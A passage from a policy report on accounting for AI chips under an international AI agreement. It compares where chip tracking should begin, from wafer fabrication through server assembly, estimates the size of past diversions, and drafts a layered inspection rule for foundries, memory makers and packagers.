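Inspection visits can also miss smuggled servers. Some smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines, according to an investigation by The Information that the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited in testimony to Congress. Inspectors could catch this by checking the electronic identifiers of a sample of the chips, and they should arrive with little warning.

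Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that signal checks give limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before deployment. That is also when a dishonest dealer has the best chance to divert the chips. A rule could require the assembler to report every serial number on shipment, and the buyer to connect the server within, say, 90 days or show it to an inspector. A missing server would then be overdue on a known date, and a named company would be responsible for it. If accounting began only at the data centre, a server diverted on the way could go unnoticed because nobody would be expecting it.

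## What each starting point misses: a worked comparison

The table compares the four starting points on the same six events. The first five resemble past events. The comparison assumes that every major chip-making country has joined the agreement, that accounting begins at only one stage, and that everyone who owns a recorded item after that stage must account for it.

"Found" means inspectors would discover a gap at their next routine count. "Late" means they would learn about the chips only when the parts reached a declared factory further along the chain. "Never" means no count would reveal a gap.

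| Event | Start at wafer fabrication | Start at HBM | Start at packaging | Start at server assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A front company buys logic dies and secretly passes them on | Found: the company can't produce the dies at its first count | Late: the dies have no entry until a packager adds recorded memory | Late: the first entry comes when a packager uses the dies | Late: the first entry comes when an assembler mounts the chips |
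| A buyer recovers memory from exempt chips | Never: the books don't cover memory | Found, if stacks inside exempt chips stay in the accounts; otherwise never | Never: an exempt chip gets no entry | Never: an exempt chip gets no entry |
| A dealer sells loose accelerators before assembly | Found: their dies are missing | Found: their memory is missing | Found: the accelerators are missing | Never: they had no entry yet |
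| A dealer re-exports finished servers | Found: the dealer can't produce them | Found: same reason | Found: same reason | Found: same reason |
| A company diverts an AI chip that has no HBM | Found: its die is missing | Never: it contains nothing on the books | Found, if the rule covers ordinary packaging plants | Found if it was in a server; never if it left as a card |
| A secret plant packages parts from declared factories | Found: the dies are missing | Found: the memory is missing | Never: the parts had no entry | Never: the parts had no entry |

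The foundry's own books would balance, so inspectors would find the front company's dies only because the accounts continue past the foundry. With the other three starting points, inspectors could find the dies years late, because Huawei was still using its stored dies in 2025.

Accounting that starts at the foundry misses memory, but this gap matters less than it seems. Recovered HBM is useful only beside a logic die, and inspectors already have a record of that die if a declared foundry made it.

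All four starting points cover re-exported servers because they all come before the sale. Inspectors would still have to read the electronic identifiers, because of the copied serial numbers that Allen described. If accounting began at the data centre instead, it would never cover these servers.

Without any accounts, evidence of re-exports arrives slowly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Supermicro case, the difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, and Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. It published the comparison in September 2026, at least eight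 months after the last of these shipments.

### Huawei's dies and memory

The six events differ greatly in size, but one way to compare them is to convert each into a number of accelerators. Huawei's stockpile is a good first example because it contained two kinds of parts. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei got 2.9 million dies from TSMC and 13 million HBM stacks. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight stacks. The table also shows the result if only 80% of the memory reached Huawei, as Epoch AI assumes.

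| | Huawei got all the stacks | Huawei got 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2.9 million | 2.9 million |
| Enough for | 1,450,000 910Cs | 1,450,000 910Cs |
| HBM stacks | 13 million | 10.4 million |
| Enough for | 1,625,000 910Cs | 1,300,000 910Cs |
| Runs out first | Dies | Memory |
| Left over | 1.4 million stacks | 300,000 dies |

Whether Huawei would run out of dies or memory first depends on how many of the 13 million memory stacks it got, which nobody outside these companies knows. The dies need 11.6 million stacks, or 89% of the total, so memory would run out first if Huawei got fewer than that.

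Uncertainty about packaging failures and the product mix does not affect this comparison. A failed package wastes its dies and memory together, so failures reduce both totals by the same proportion. The older 910B uses one die and four memory stacks, the same ratio as the 910C.

The number of dies does matter. With the CSIS estimate of 2 million dies instead of 2.9 million, Huawei could make only a million 910Cs, and the dies would run out first in both columns.

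An inspector who counts only one kind of part gets a ceiling on production that may be too high. The inspector would overestimate the number of accelerators Huawei could make by 175,000 using only the memory records in the first column, and by 150,000 using only the die records in the second. An inspector with both records can use the lower ceiling.

The leftover parts also determine what a company will look for, which is dies if it has 1.4 million spare stacks and memory if it has 300,000 spare dies. Reuters' report that Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for HBM fits the second case better, though Huawei also gets dies from SMIC, which makes any memory shortage worse.

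### How large each gap has been

Converting these parts to H100-equivalents allows a comparison with smuggled NVIDIA chips. Patel and colleagues give 300 petaflops for a Huawei system with 384 910Cs, or about 79% of an H100 per chip. The rest of the table uses Epoch AI's estimates, the CSIS die count for the lower figure in the first row, and an assumption that 80% of packages work.

| Event | Approximate size in H100-equivalents |
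|---|---|
| Dies bought through a front company | 630,000–920,000, given enough memory |
| Smuggled memory, including memory from exempt chips | 160,000 over 2025 and 2026 |
| Smuggled accelerators and servers | 660,000 up to the end of 2025 |
| Huawei accelerators without HBM | 380,000 in 2026 |

These figures can't be added together because Huawei may have used smuggled memory in the same accelerators as TSMC dies, and the total would count those accelerators twice. The memory figure is also little more than a guess. The last row covers ordinary production rather than diversion, but it shows how much computing power an HBM ledger would leave out.

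Still, the differences are large enough to be useful. The memory event is the smallest of the four, and it is the only one a foundry ledger would never show. An HBM ledger would miss more than twice that amount in a single year. A ledger that began at packaging or server assembly would eventually include the accelerators made from the front company's dies, but only if Huawei used declared plants.

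### What a 1% error can hide

Wafer fabrication does best in these comparisons, but it is also where a small error could hide the most, because so few of a foundry's advanced wafers are for AI. The calculation is:

share of AI supply hidden = share of all output hidden × share of the hidden output that is AI ÷ share of all output that is AI

Epoch AI estimates that the world's foundries made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers for chips shipped in 2025, and that about 12% of those wafers went to the four largest AI chip designers. At the middle of that range, 1% of production is 33,500 wafers. If all 33,500 carry AI chips, they equal about 8% of the four designers' supply (1% × 100% ÷ 12%).

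The same error at a packaging plant would hide much less. Over 90% of CoWoS output goes to the four designers, so hiding 1% of that output hides about 1.1% of their supply. The result for HBM is almost the same.

If a wafer has room for 60 B200 dies and 55% of them pass, 33,500 wafers contain enough good dies for about 550,000 B200s. By comparison, one per cent of CoWoS output is about 6,000 packaging wafers, which have room for about 96,000 B200s.

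The 8% figure assumes that every hidden wafer is an AI wafer. That assumption suits a foundry that is cheating, since it has no reason to hide phone chips, but it doesn't suit honest mistakes. If a clerk lost records at random, only 12% of the missing wafers would be for AI, and the loss would be 1% of the AI supply.

By checking designs, inspectors can bring the share of AI wafers that a cheating foundry could hide much closer to 1%. If they keep a separate account for each design and tolerate a 1% error in each, the foundry could hide only 1% of its AI wafers, or about 4,000, because it could no longer use the much larger number of phone wafers as cover.

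This works only if the wafers in the phone accounts contain phone chips. Inspectors can check this by looking at finished wafers, since the dies are visible and an accelerator die can be eight times as large as a phone processor. If 1% of all wafers were mislabeled, a random sample of 300 would probably include at least one, as with the missing servers.

A sample from the foundry's list would miss any wafers the foundry had left off. To find those, inspectors would have to choose wafers from the production line or compare the list with the lithography machines' logs of which masks they used. Splitting an accelerator into small dies would defeat the design checks too.

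Estimates from outside the factory are far too rough to replace these checks. For TSMC's 3 nm process alone, Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's 2025 totals differ by about 93,000 wafers, nearly three times the 33,500 in the example.

An inspector should perhaps worry less about missing wafers than about yields. The next table adds two false yield reports from earlier examples.

| What the company hides or misreports | Share of AI supply hidden |
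|---|---|
| 1% of all advanced wafers, with no design checks | 8.3% |
| 1% of wafers in each design's account | 1% |
| A logic die yield of 65% instead of the true 70% | 7.1% |
| 1% of CoWoS output | 1.1% |
| A packaging yield of 95% instead of the true 98% | 3.1% |
| 1% of HBM | 1.1% |

By understating its yield by five percentage points, a foundry could therefore hide almost as many chips as 1% of the world's advanced wafers would produce, even if it reported every wafer. Design checks would not reveal this, because the design is correct. Inspectors would have to retest the rejected dies.

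The wafer problem should shrink as AI takes up more of the foundries' capacity. Using a later and more detailed model, Epoch AI estimates the four designers' share of advanced logic at about 7% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Hiding 1% of wafers would therefore have hidden 14% of their supply in 2024 and 10% in 2025, but would hide only 3% if their share reached a third.

### Chips that already exist

Wherever accounting begins, the parties would have to declare the chips they already have, and inspectors would have to look for any they left out.

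Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how hard this would be. They count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a known owner. They say Epoch AI had located the buildings holding 15%.

Both numbers need some correction. The 20.2 million figure is for H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, not physical chips, so inspectors would have a different number of chips to count.

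The 15% figure is out of date. It comes from the first version of Epoch AI's data centre database, which covered 13 large American sites with 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. By March 2026 the database covered 26% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts coverage at an estimated 44% by September, across 86 sites. A small research group working from satellite images and building permits nearly tripled its coverage in less than a year, so governments with inspectors and tax records could presumably do better.

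Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 71% of the world's AI computing power. If all five declared their chips honestly, most of the opening inventory would be complete.

The difficult part is the 4.5 million that Epoch AI couldn't trace to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.1 million of these to China as a whole and 3.4 million to "other" owners. Epoch AI says the second group includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses with their own machines, and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million with no known owner. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden data centre.

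This limit is very rough. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's NVIDIA chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. That accidental error alone was as large as the whole amount that Koopmanschap and Barten suspect might be hidden.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts most chips when the designer records a sale, which may be when a server assembler receives them. Its total excludes unsold chips, such as NVIDIA's stock of H200s. Inspectors also can't use it to find out which country a company's chips are in.

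Whether inspectors could find undeclared chips depends on how the owner spreads them out. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes:

- **10,000 H100-equivalents** use about 10 megawatts, and their cooling equipment looks unusual on such a small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test.
- **1,000 H100-equivalents** can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. The program missed all four of the sites below 10 megawatts.
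- **100 H100-equivalents** fit in a 12-metre shipping container and look like nothing in particular from above.

A million H100-equivalents would fill 100 sites of the largest size or 10,000 containers. The 100 sites would probably be visible in satellite images unless the owner disguised them, but the containers wouldn't be. The containers would all need staff and power, though, and chips spread over so many places would be less useful for training a large model.

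The starting point affects what the opening inventory must include. If accounting starts at server assembly, inspectors need to count only machines and the accelerators waiting to go into them. They also need to count old dies if it starts at the wafer, or old memory if it starts at HBM. If inspectors don't count these parts, a packager could later produce accelerators from unrecorded parts, and inspectors couldn't tell whether those came from an old stockpile or a secret factory.

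Old chips will matter less over time if production continues. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA alone to make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the companies it tracks had sold by the end of 2025. One million hidden H100-equivalents would fall from 5% of the world's stock to little more than 2% within a year. But if an agreement stopped or sharply limited production, the opening inventory would remain important for as long as the chips kept working.

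### Could someone build a secret chip plant?

In the last row of the first table, the secret packaging plant is assumed to get its parts from declared factories. A secret foundry would be harder to detect because its dies would not appear in anyone's records. If it made chips without HBM, a memory ledger wouldn't reveal them either.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can do this today for leading AI chips, and they expect that to hold for the next few years, because the plant would be too large and complex to build in secret. They argue this only briefly, but it is easy to believe. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and it would presumably notice if one went missing.

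The same is less clearly true of chips that are merely good enough. SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV machines by printing each layer in several steps with older equipment. A plant that did this poorly could still be useful if its dies were small. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect rate where 70% of phone-sized dies pass, only 12% of the largest accelerator dies would. Huawei has already moved towards smaller dies, from two of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950.

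Stacking could help older processes further. Huawei plans to place one layer of logic on top of another, and hopes that by 2031 stacked 5 nm dies will match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process. American export controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment this needs. But the first Ascend chip with stacked logic isn't due until 2030, and bonding two large, hot dies may be much harder than bonding the phone chips Huawei is starting with.

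The agreement's limits could also change where accounting should begin. If better algorithms made a small number of chips dangerous, a small, fairly simple plant could make enough of them to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that hidden data centres would become a problem before hidden foundries did, because even a small foundry is easier to find than the computers it supplies.

### What China's known plants make

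China is the most important case because it has its own foundries, memory makers and packagers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while NVIDIA sold 4.5 million chips. It forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power of NVIDIA's output, and less than the 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks.

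Only about 240,000 of the 2026 Ascend chips use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had no other memory, it could make chips equivalent to around a million H100s in 2028, or 1% of NVIDIA's output. A very optimistic calculation for 2030 gives 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents. These figures leave out Cambricon and other Chinese designers, so China's total is higher.

Undeclared production can be a serious breach even if it is a small share of the world's output. A government that wanted 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, about the size of the largest known AI data centre in September 2024, would need 200,000 Ascend 950s, or 400,000 dies. If a wafer has room for 140 dies and half of them pass, making that many would take about 5,700 wafers, or 480 a month for a year.

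The government would have little reason to build a secret foundry to make 480 wafers a month, because even a small plant needs nearly every type of machine that a large one does. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for almost 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, so the government could get what it needed by hiding about 1% of that.

Undeclared production at a known plant is therefore the more likely danger, and the starting point affects who could detect it. The government could give the undeclared chips slower memory, as Huawei does with the 950PR, and package them at an unlisted plant. The chips would then cause no discrepancy in the accounts of a memory maker, a declared packager or a server assembler. Inspectors at SMIC might catch them, but only if they could detect a 1% error in its wafer count.

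## Writing the rule: one starting point or several layers

Most published proposals for an international AI agreement would track chips from the factory onwards, but they discuss only briefly which factory to start from. Negotiators therefore have good arguments for monitoring production, but much less guidance on where the accounting should begin.

### Where the published proposals begin

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a complete rule. Its monitoring of production starts with fabrication and covers HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. If they can't track what a plant makes, the plant must stop making AI chips until they can. For chips already in use, a separate article gives each country 120 days to move all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities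 and submit a register, which it must update at least every 90 days.

The draft therefore has two starting points, the factory for new chips and the data centre for old ones. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex, so a drafter still has to decide whether "monitoring" a foundry means counting every die or only watching the factory gate. Their reasons for monitoring production are that few companies are involved and that inspectors can easily tell AI chips from other kinds, so monitoring would have little effect on other products. But these reasons apply at least as well to packaging plants, so they don't explain why the accounts should begin a stage earlier.

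Scher and Thiergart leave open whether chips should first be counted in data centres or at fabrication plants. They argue in more detail for tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, partly because newer training methods let many small sites work together as one large one.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes supply-chain verification as important for many agreements but leaves the details to other publications. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the locations and owners of a random sample of chips "from manufacturing to end-of-life destruction", but does not specify a manufacturing step. Ansari describes a registry that runs from fabrication to destruction and compares it to nuclear accountancy, although nuclear accountancy starts well after mining.

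Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including most of these. Six track chip production and seven keep a registry of where chips are, but only three inspect fabrication plants and only two control chipmaking equipment. They argue for tracking from fabrication but leave out legal and commercial objections, which they say may become a problem before the technical limits do. This is a large omission when choosing a starting point, because the main arguments against starting at the foundry are commercial.

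### The case for one early start

One argument for keeping full accounts from the wafer onwards is that inspectors can't recreate records nobody made, so it is safer to keep some they may end up ignoring. In the six-event comparison, accounts that began at the foundry covered die banks, secret packaging plants and chips without HBM. They missed only recovered memory, which is useless without a logic die.

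A single early start is also simple, because every later site would use the same list of dies and nobody could argue about which rules applied to a half-finished chip. Foundries already track their wafers closely. A specialist in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people inside the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A foundry that wanted to secretly produce an undeclared design would need many employees to keep quiet about it.

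The drawback is that inspectors would have to keep complete records at plants where about nine in ten wafers have nothing to do with AI, and would need yield figures that foundries guard closely.

### The case for one late start

Inspectors have to visit data centres anyway to count existing chips. If accounting began there, they would not need access to a foundry. Scher and Thiergart think physical counts could begin immediately, while a foundry ledger would have to wait for detailed procedures and trained staff.

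Starting late also focuses the accounting on the stage where chips become dangerous. Bare dies can't train a model, and a few accelerators in a workstation can't train a leading one. Someone could try to hide a large training run by spreading it over many small sites, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that this is less efficient and takes more hardware in total. A registry covering most of the world's chips would therefore be hard to evade this way without large-scale smuggling or secret manufacture.

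Accounting that starts early in the supply chain also depends on tracing chips through many distributors and resellers. Avellar considers it infeasible to trace every chip this way and recommends tracing a random sample.

However, Avellar also notes that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector with the packager's list of electronic identifiers could have asked to read a few from the machines, and would have found none in the replicas.

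### The case for layers

A layered rule would require full accounts from packaging onward and lighter declarations for wafers and memory. Inspectors would do the expensive work at packaging, where it is most useful, because a finished package is the first object they can test and a 1% error at a packaging plant hides only about 1% of the AI supply. Earlier in the chain, they would collect just enough information to calculate how many packages there should be. Uranium safeguards work roughly this way under paragraph 34 and the Additional Protocol.

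The lighter declarations risk becoming a formality, because a foundry could understate its yield undetected unless somebody retested the rejected dies. A layered rule for chips therefore needs much more frequent reporting than the uranium rule, and real inspections at foundries. This makes it more like a rule that starts accounting at the foundry than the name "layered" suggests. The main difference is that inspectors would check samples of the foundry's work instead of accounting for every die.

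### A layered rule in plain words

The numbers in this draft are only examples, but a real rule would need a number in each of these places.

1. A "candidate die" is a logic die made on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process that is larger than 200 mm², or that will go into a package with more than 200 mm² of such dies in total. Inspectors can release a design from this category after testing the finished product.
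2. Each month, a country declares every site that makes or stores candidate dies or HBM. For each design, it gives the wafers started and finished, the dies or stacks that passed and failed, and the stock at the end of the month. Makers keep the failures until an inspector releases them.
3. An owner with fewer than 1,000 candidate dies and fewer than 4,000 HBM stacks, counted across all its sites, doesn't have to declare them.
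4. Before candidate dies or HBM stacks leave a site, the sender reports how many there are and where they are going. The recipient reports how many arrived within seven days. This applies to shipments within a country as well as across borders, and to every country.
5. Full accountancy begins when a packager mounts the dies on a substrate, if the finished package will exceed the performance threshold. A chip made without that step enters the accounts before it leaves the plant that finishes it. Each chip gets its own entry, which lists the dies and HBM stacks inside. Imported chips get an entry on arrival.
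6. A candidate die or HBM stack stays on the books until it goes into a chip with its own entry, inspectors see it destroyed, or they agree that nobody could practicably recover it. Anyone who builds one into an exempt product reports how many of those products they sold, and to whom.
7. Inspectors visit packaging plants routinely. At 24 hours' notice, they may also visit a foundry or memory plant, examine any wafers on the line, retest rejects and follow an order to its packager.

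Clause 4 is the biggest departure from paragraph 34, which requires reports only at borders and exempts exports to nuclear-weapon states. Under clause 4, TSMC would have had to name the site receiving Sophgo's dies, and that site would have had a week to confirm their arrival. A dishonest site could have confirmed and then passed them on, but it would have had a declared stock for inspectors to count.

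The monthly timetable matters because a finished wafer can become a shipped accelerator within months. An accelerator made from a wafer finished on 1 January 2027 would ship in about March 2027, but under the Additional Protocol's yearly timetable, the wafer might not appear in a declaration until May 2028. With monthly declarations due two weeks after the end of the month, inspectors would know about the wafer by mid-February, roughly a month before the accelerator shipped.

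The exemption in clause 3 covers enough parts for about 500 B200s, or 1,250 H100-equivalents. It spares repair shops and university laboratories a lot of paperwork. But a government could gather undeclared parts from several exempt owners, so the limits should be low enough that doing this would be slow and involve many people.

For chips that have reached their users, a treaty could adopt Scher and colleagues' rules. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage their parts without permission. The salvage rule would help close the loophole that buyers have used to recover memory from other products.

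Their draft is less strict about small groups of chips, which can stay outside declared facilities. They considered registering every sale but decided against it, partly because they expect few chips to be left over once owners have registered the large clusters. This seems a little optimistic, since a buyer could collect 10,000 H100-equivalents from 667 owners who each had 15. The packager would already have created an entry for each chip, so keeping that entry open and having small owners report when they sell would take little extra work.

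### One batch under the rule

The table follows the 1,000 wafers from the earlier foundry example. Twenty break, and the rest become dies for B200s. Each B200 needs two dies and eight HBM stacks, and the packaging yield is 98%.

| Stage | What happens | What the books show |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 980 wafers yield 41,160 good dies and 17,640 rejects | Totals for the design in the monthly declaration |
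| Shipment of dies | 40,000 dies go to a packager abroad | Matching reports from both sites, and 1,160 dies in the foundry's stock |
| Shipment of memory | 160,000 HBM stacks go to the same packager | Matching reports from both sites |
| Packaging | The packager mounts 20,000 B200s, and 19,600 pass the final test | 20,000 entries, 400 of which close when inspectors see the failures destroyed |
| Server assembly | 19,584 B200s fill 272 racks, with 16 left as spares | 19,600 entries with a new location |
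| Data centre | The owner installs the racks | The same entries, now in the cluster register |

Even the 16 spares total about 40 H100-equivalents, well above the limit for an undeclared cluster. The owner would have to keep them in a declared facility or split them into groups of no more than six.

If the packager made 500 of the B200s for someone else and left them out of the accounts, it would have to explain at the next routine count what had happened to 1,000 dies and 4,000 HBM stacks.

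A dishonest foundry would have a better chance. With the false yield report from the earlier example, it could hide enough dies from this batch for 1,470 B200s. Suppose inspectors check one batch in four, chosen at random, and have a 95% chance of exposing the lie in a batch they check. They then have about a 24% chance of catching the foundry on any single batch. If it cheats on 12 batches, they have a 96% chance of catching it at least once, but by then it may have hidden enough dies for 17,640 B200s, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents.

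The lighter layer would therefore probably expose a long-running programme but could easily miss a single theft. Inspectors could check every batch for about four times the cost. Whether they should depends on how many hidden chips the parties consider dangerous, a judgment that is more about AI than accounting.

### Foundry secrets and ordinary chips

Companies will object to showing inspectors their production data. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" from companies and governments if inspectors try to verify how the most advanced chips are made, because the trade secrets involved are so valuable. But Harack and colleagues are discussing the harder task of proving that a chip contains no hidden circuits. Inspectors would need to understand the design and the manufacturing process to do that, but they can count dies without seeing either.

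The layered rule would still reveal yields. To limit the damage, inspectors could read the figures at the plant and take away only their conclusion about whether a batch balances. A more ambitious option would borrow a method that Harack and colleagues discuss for checking AI models. Both sides approve a program and run it on hardware they both trust, and it returns a result without showing either side the other's data. The program could compare a foundry's figures with a packager's, but inspectors would still have to check the figures against the physical stock.

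Codes alone are not enough for customers' names, because a code would have hidden Sophgo. The foundry could keep the list of real names on site, and inspectors could consult it for any very large order or any order whose recipient failed to confirm delivery. Some governments may refuse even this, and the parties would then have to accept starting at packaging without reliable information about dies.

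Makers of phones and cars complain instead that they would bear the cost of a rule about AI. That cost depends heavily on which manufacturing processes the rule covers. Scher and colleagues define advanced chips as those made at 28 nanometres or better, and would restrict selling them to countries outside the agreement. If the accounts used the same threshold, they would cover many more chips for cars and household appliances than they would at 16 nanometres.

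Under the draft above, a typical phone processor is too small to be a candidate die, so its maker would file nothing. Inspectors might check that the maker's wafers contained phone chips. A large laptop processor would need one test before inspectors released the design.

TSMC's recent halt to many Chinese orders shows how badly a broad presumption can affect ordinary products. But that presumption is part of an export control, which stops a doubtful chip from shipping. An accounting system would only require the maker to report it. This is a good reason to keep the accounts separate from decisions about who may buy chips. Negotiators could then accept a broad definition, since a mistake would mean extra paperwork for a company rather than a lost customer.

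### Countries with their own supply chains

The layered rule relies heavily on comparing one company's records with another's. This works well when the dies come from Taiwan, the memory from South Korea and the servers from an American company, but less well when one government can pressure the foundry, the memory maker and the packager. That government could make all three falsify their records so that they match. China is the obvious example, but the problem could arise elsewhere as more countries build complete supply chains.

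Inspectors would need more physical evidence in such a country. They could check every batch at the foundry instead of one in four, or begin full accountancy at the wafer. To avoid singling out China, the rule could apply the stricter checks to any supply chain whose logic, memory and packaging all came from the same country, a condition the United States might eventually meet too.

Employees could also reveal that records are false. But Harack and colleagues warn that a government could use only people it trusts, or keep witnesses away from inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China use their own intelligence agencies alongside the common inspectors. This seems sensible, though smaller countries would then depend on what the two were willing to share.

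Countries outside the agreement would not have to declare anything. Scher and colleagues would normally refuse them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and control sales of other advanced chips to them. The layered rule would help enforce these restrictions, because no recipient in a non-member country could confirm a shipment of dies in the accounts.

### Counting the same chip twice

An accounting system could record a B200 as two dies, eight HBM stacks, one package and one seventy-second of a rack. Under a treaty limiting each country's computing power, adding these together would give a meaningless total.

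The solution is to apply the limit only to finished chips and keep the parts in separate accounts. When the packager creates an entry for a B200, the entries for its parts close. In the worked batch, the foundry's remaining 1,160 dies would not count towards anyone's limit. Inspectors could report them separately as enough for up to 580 more B200s, if the owner could obtain 4,640 HBM stacks. Governments would want that figure, since a country with a modest number of accelerators and a huge die bank could quickly add more accelerators.

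Chips that move between countries can also be counted twice. If the buyer updates its register in January and the seller doesn't update its own until March, both may list the same rack for two months. The notice that Scher and colleagues require before a transfer should therefore include the date on which responsibility passes to the buyer. Inspectors could then assign the rack to one country even before both registers were up to date.

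### Tracking the machines that make the chips

A ledger of chips works only if inspectors know about the factories that make them. Several proposals would therefore also track chipmaking equipment, and Harack and colleagues suggest doing so specifically to find every relevant factory. ASML's EUV machines are each about the size of a bus, so they are far easier to track than accelerators.

Scher and colleagues would control chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of chips between members would normally go ahead, but the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of equipment. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. Without the approval requirement, a country could join the agreement, buy enough equipment to build its own supply chain, and then leave.

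The case for tracking equipment as well as chips becomes stronger if better algorithms make smaller numbers of chips dangerous, because a small secret plant could then make enough of them. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking both to prepare for this.

Tracking EUV machines alone wouldn't be enough, since SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without them. Scher and colleagues' definition also includes equipment for deposition, etching, measurement, testing and advanced packaging. Much of this equipment is common in factories that make ordinary chips, so tracking all of it would be a large job. A drafter could again use layers. Each EUV machine would have its own entry and regular inspections, while manufacturers of the other listed equipment would report sales and deliveries. Ansari adds photomasks and high-purity silicon wafers to the possible checks, and an unexplained order for either might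 reveal a plant that had bought its machines second-hand.

China would have good reason to oppose the approval rule, because it depends on foreign equipment more than the United States does and an American veto could preserve that disadvantage. But the parties could agree to declare every machine and its location even if they couldn't agree on who may buy one. They would lose some protection against a country that planned to leave the agreement, but they would still see its capacity growing.

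### Revising the rule

Changes in technology will eventually make parts of any draft obsolete. TSMC plans to replace packaging wafers with panels, Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on another, and some designers already build AI chips without HBM. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated enough for this kind of control. Scher and colleagues would slow some of these changes by restricting research on chip manufacturing and on more efficient AI chips, but many companies and governments would resist those restrictions more strongly than inspections.

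A good definition can cover some changes in how chips are made. Clause 5 would still apply if the substrate were attached to a panel. If a foundry began stacking logic and memory before the dies left the plant, the rule could use the words "process stage" from paragraph 34(c) to start full accountancy inside the foundry.

Other changes will require a decision. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on training, the size of a registered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Production monitoring isn't on that list and probably should be, but 30 days would be too short because a wafer started on the day of the decision would still be in the foundry when the temporary rule expired. Six months would cover most of the time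 it takes to turn a wafer into an accelerator.

Ordinary revisions could follow a yearly review that uses the declarations to calculate how much of each stage's output was for AI. Either country could still veto a change that hurt its own companies. To reduce this risk, the parties could agree on some changes in advance. For example, if AI chips reached a third of advanced wafer production, full accountancy would move to the wafer after 12 months' notice unless both countries voted against it. At that share, a small error in the wafer count would hide much less of the AI supply than it would today, and inspectors would see less unrelated business.

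Companies will also dispute whether a particular product belongs in the accounts. The inspecting body should make the first decision and hear appeals within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days. The product should stay in the accounts during the appeal, because inspectors can easily delete an unnecessary entry but may never find a chip that left the factory unrecorded.
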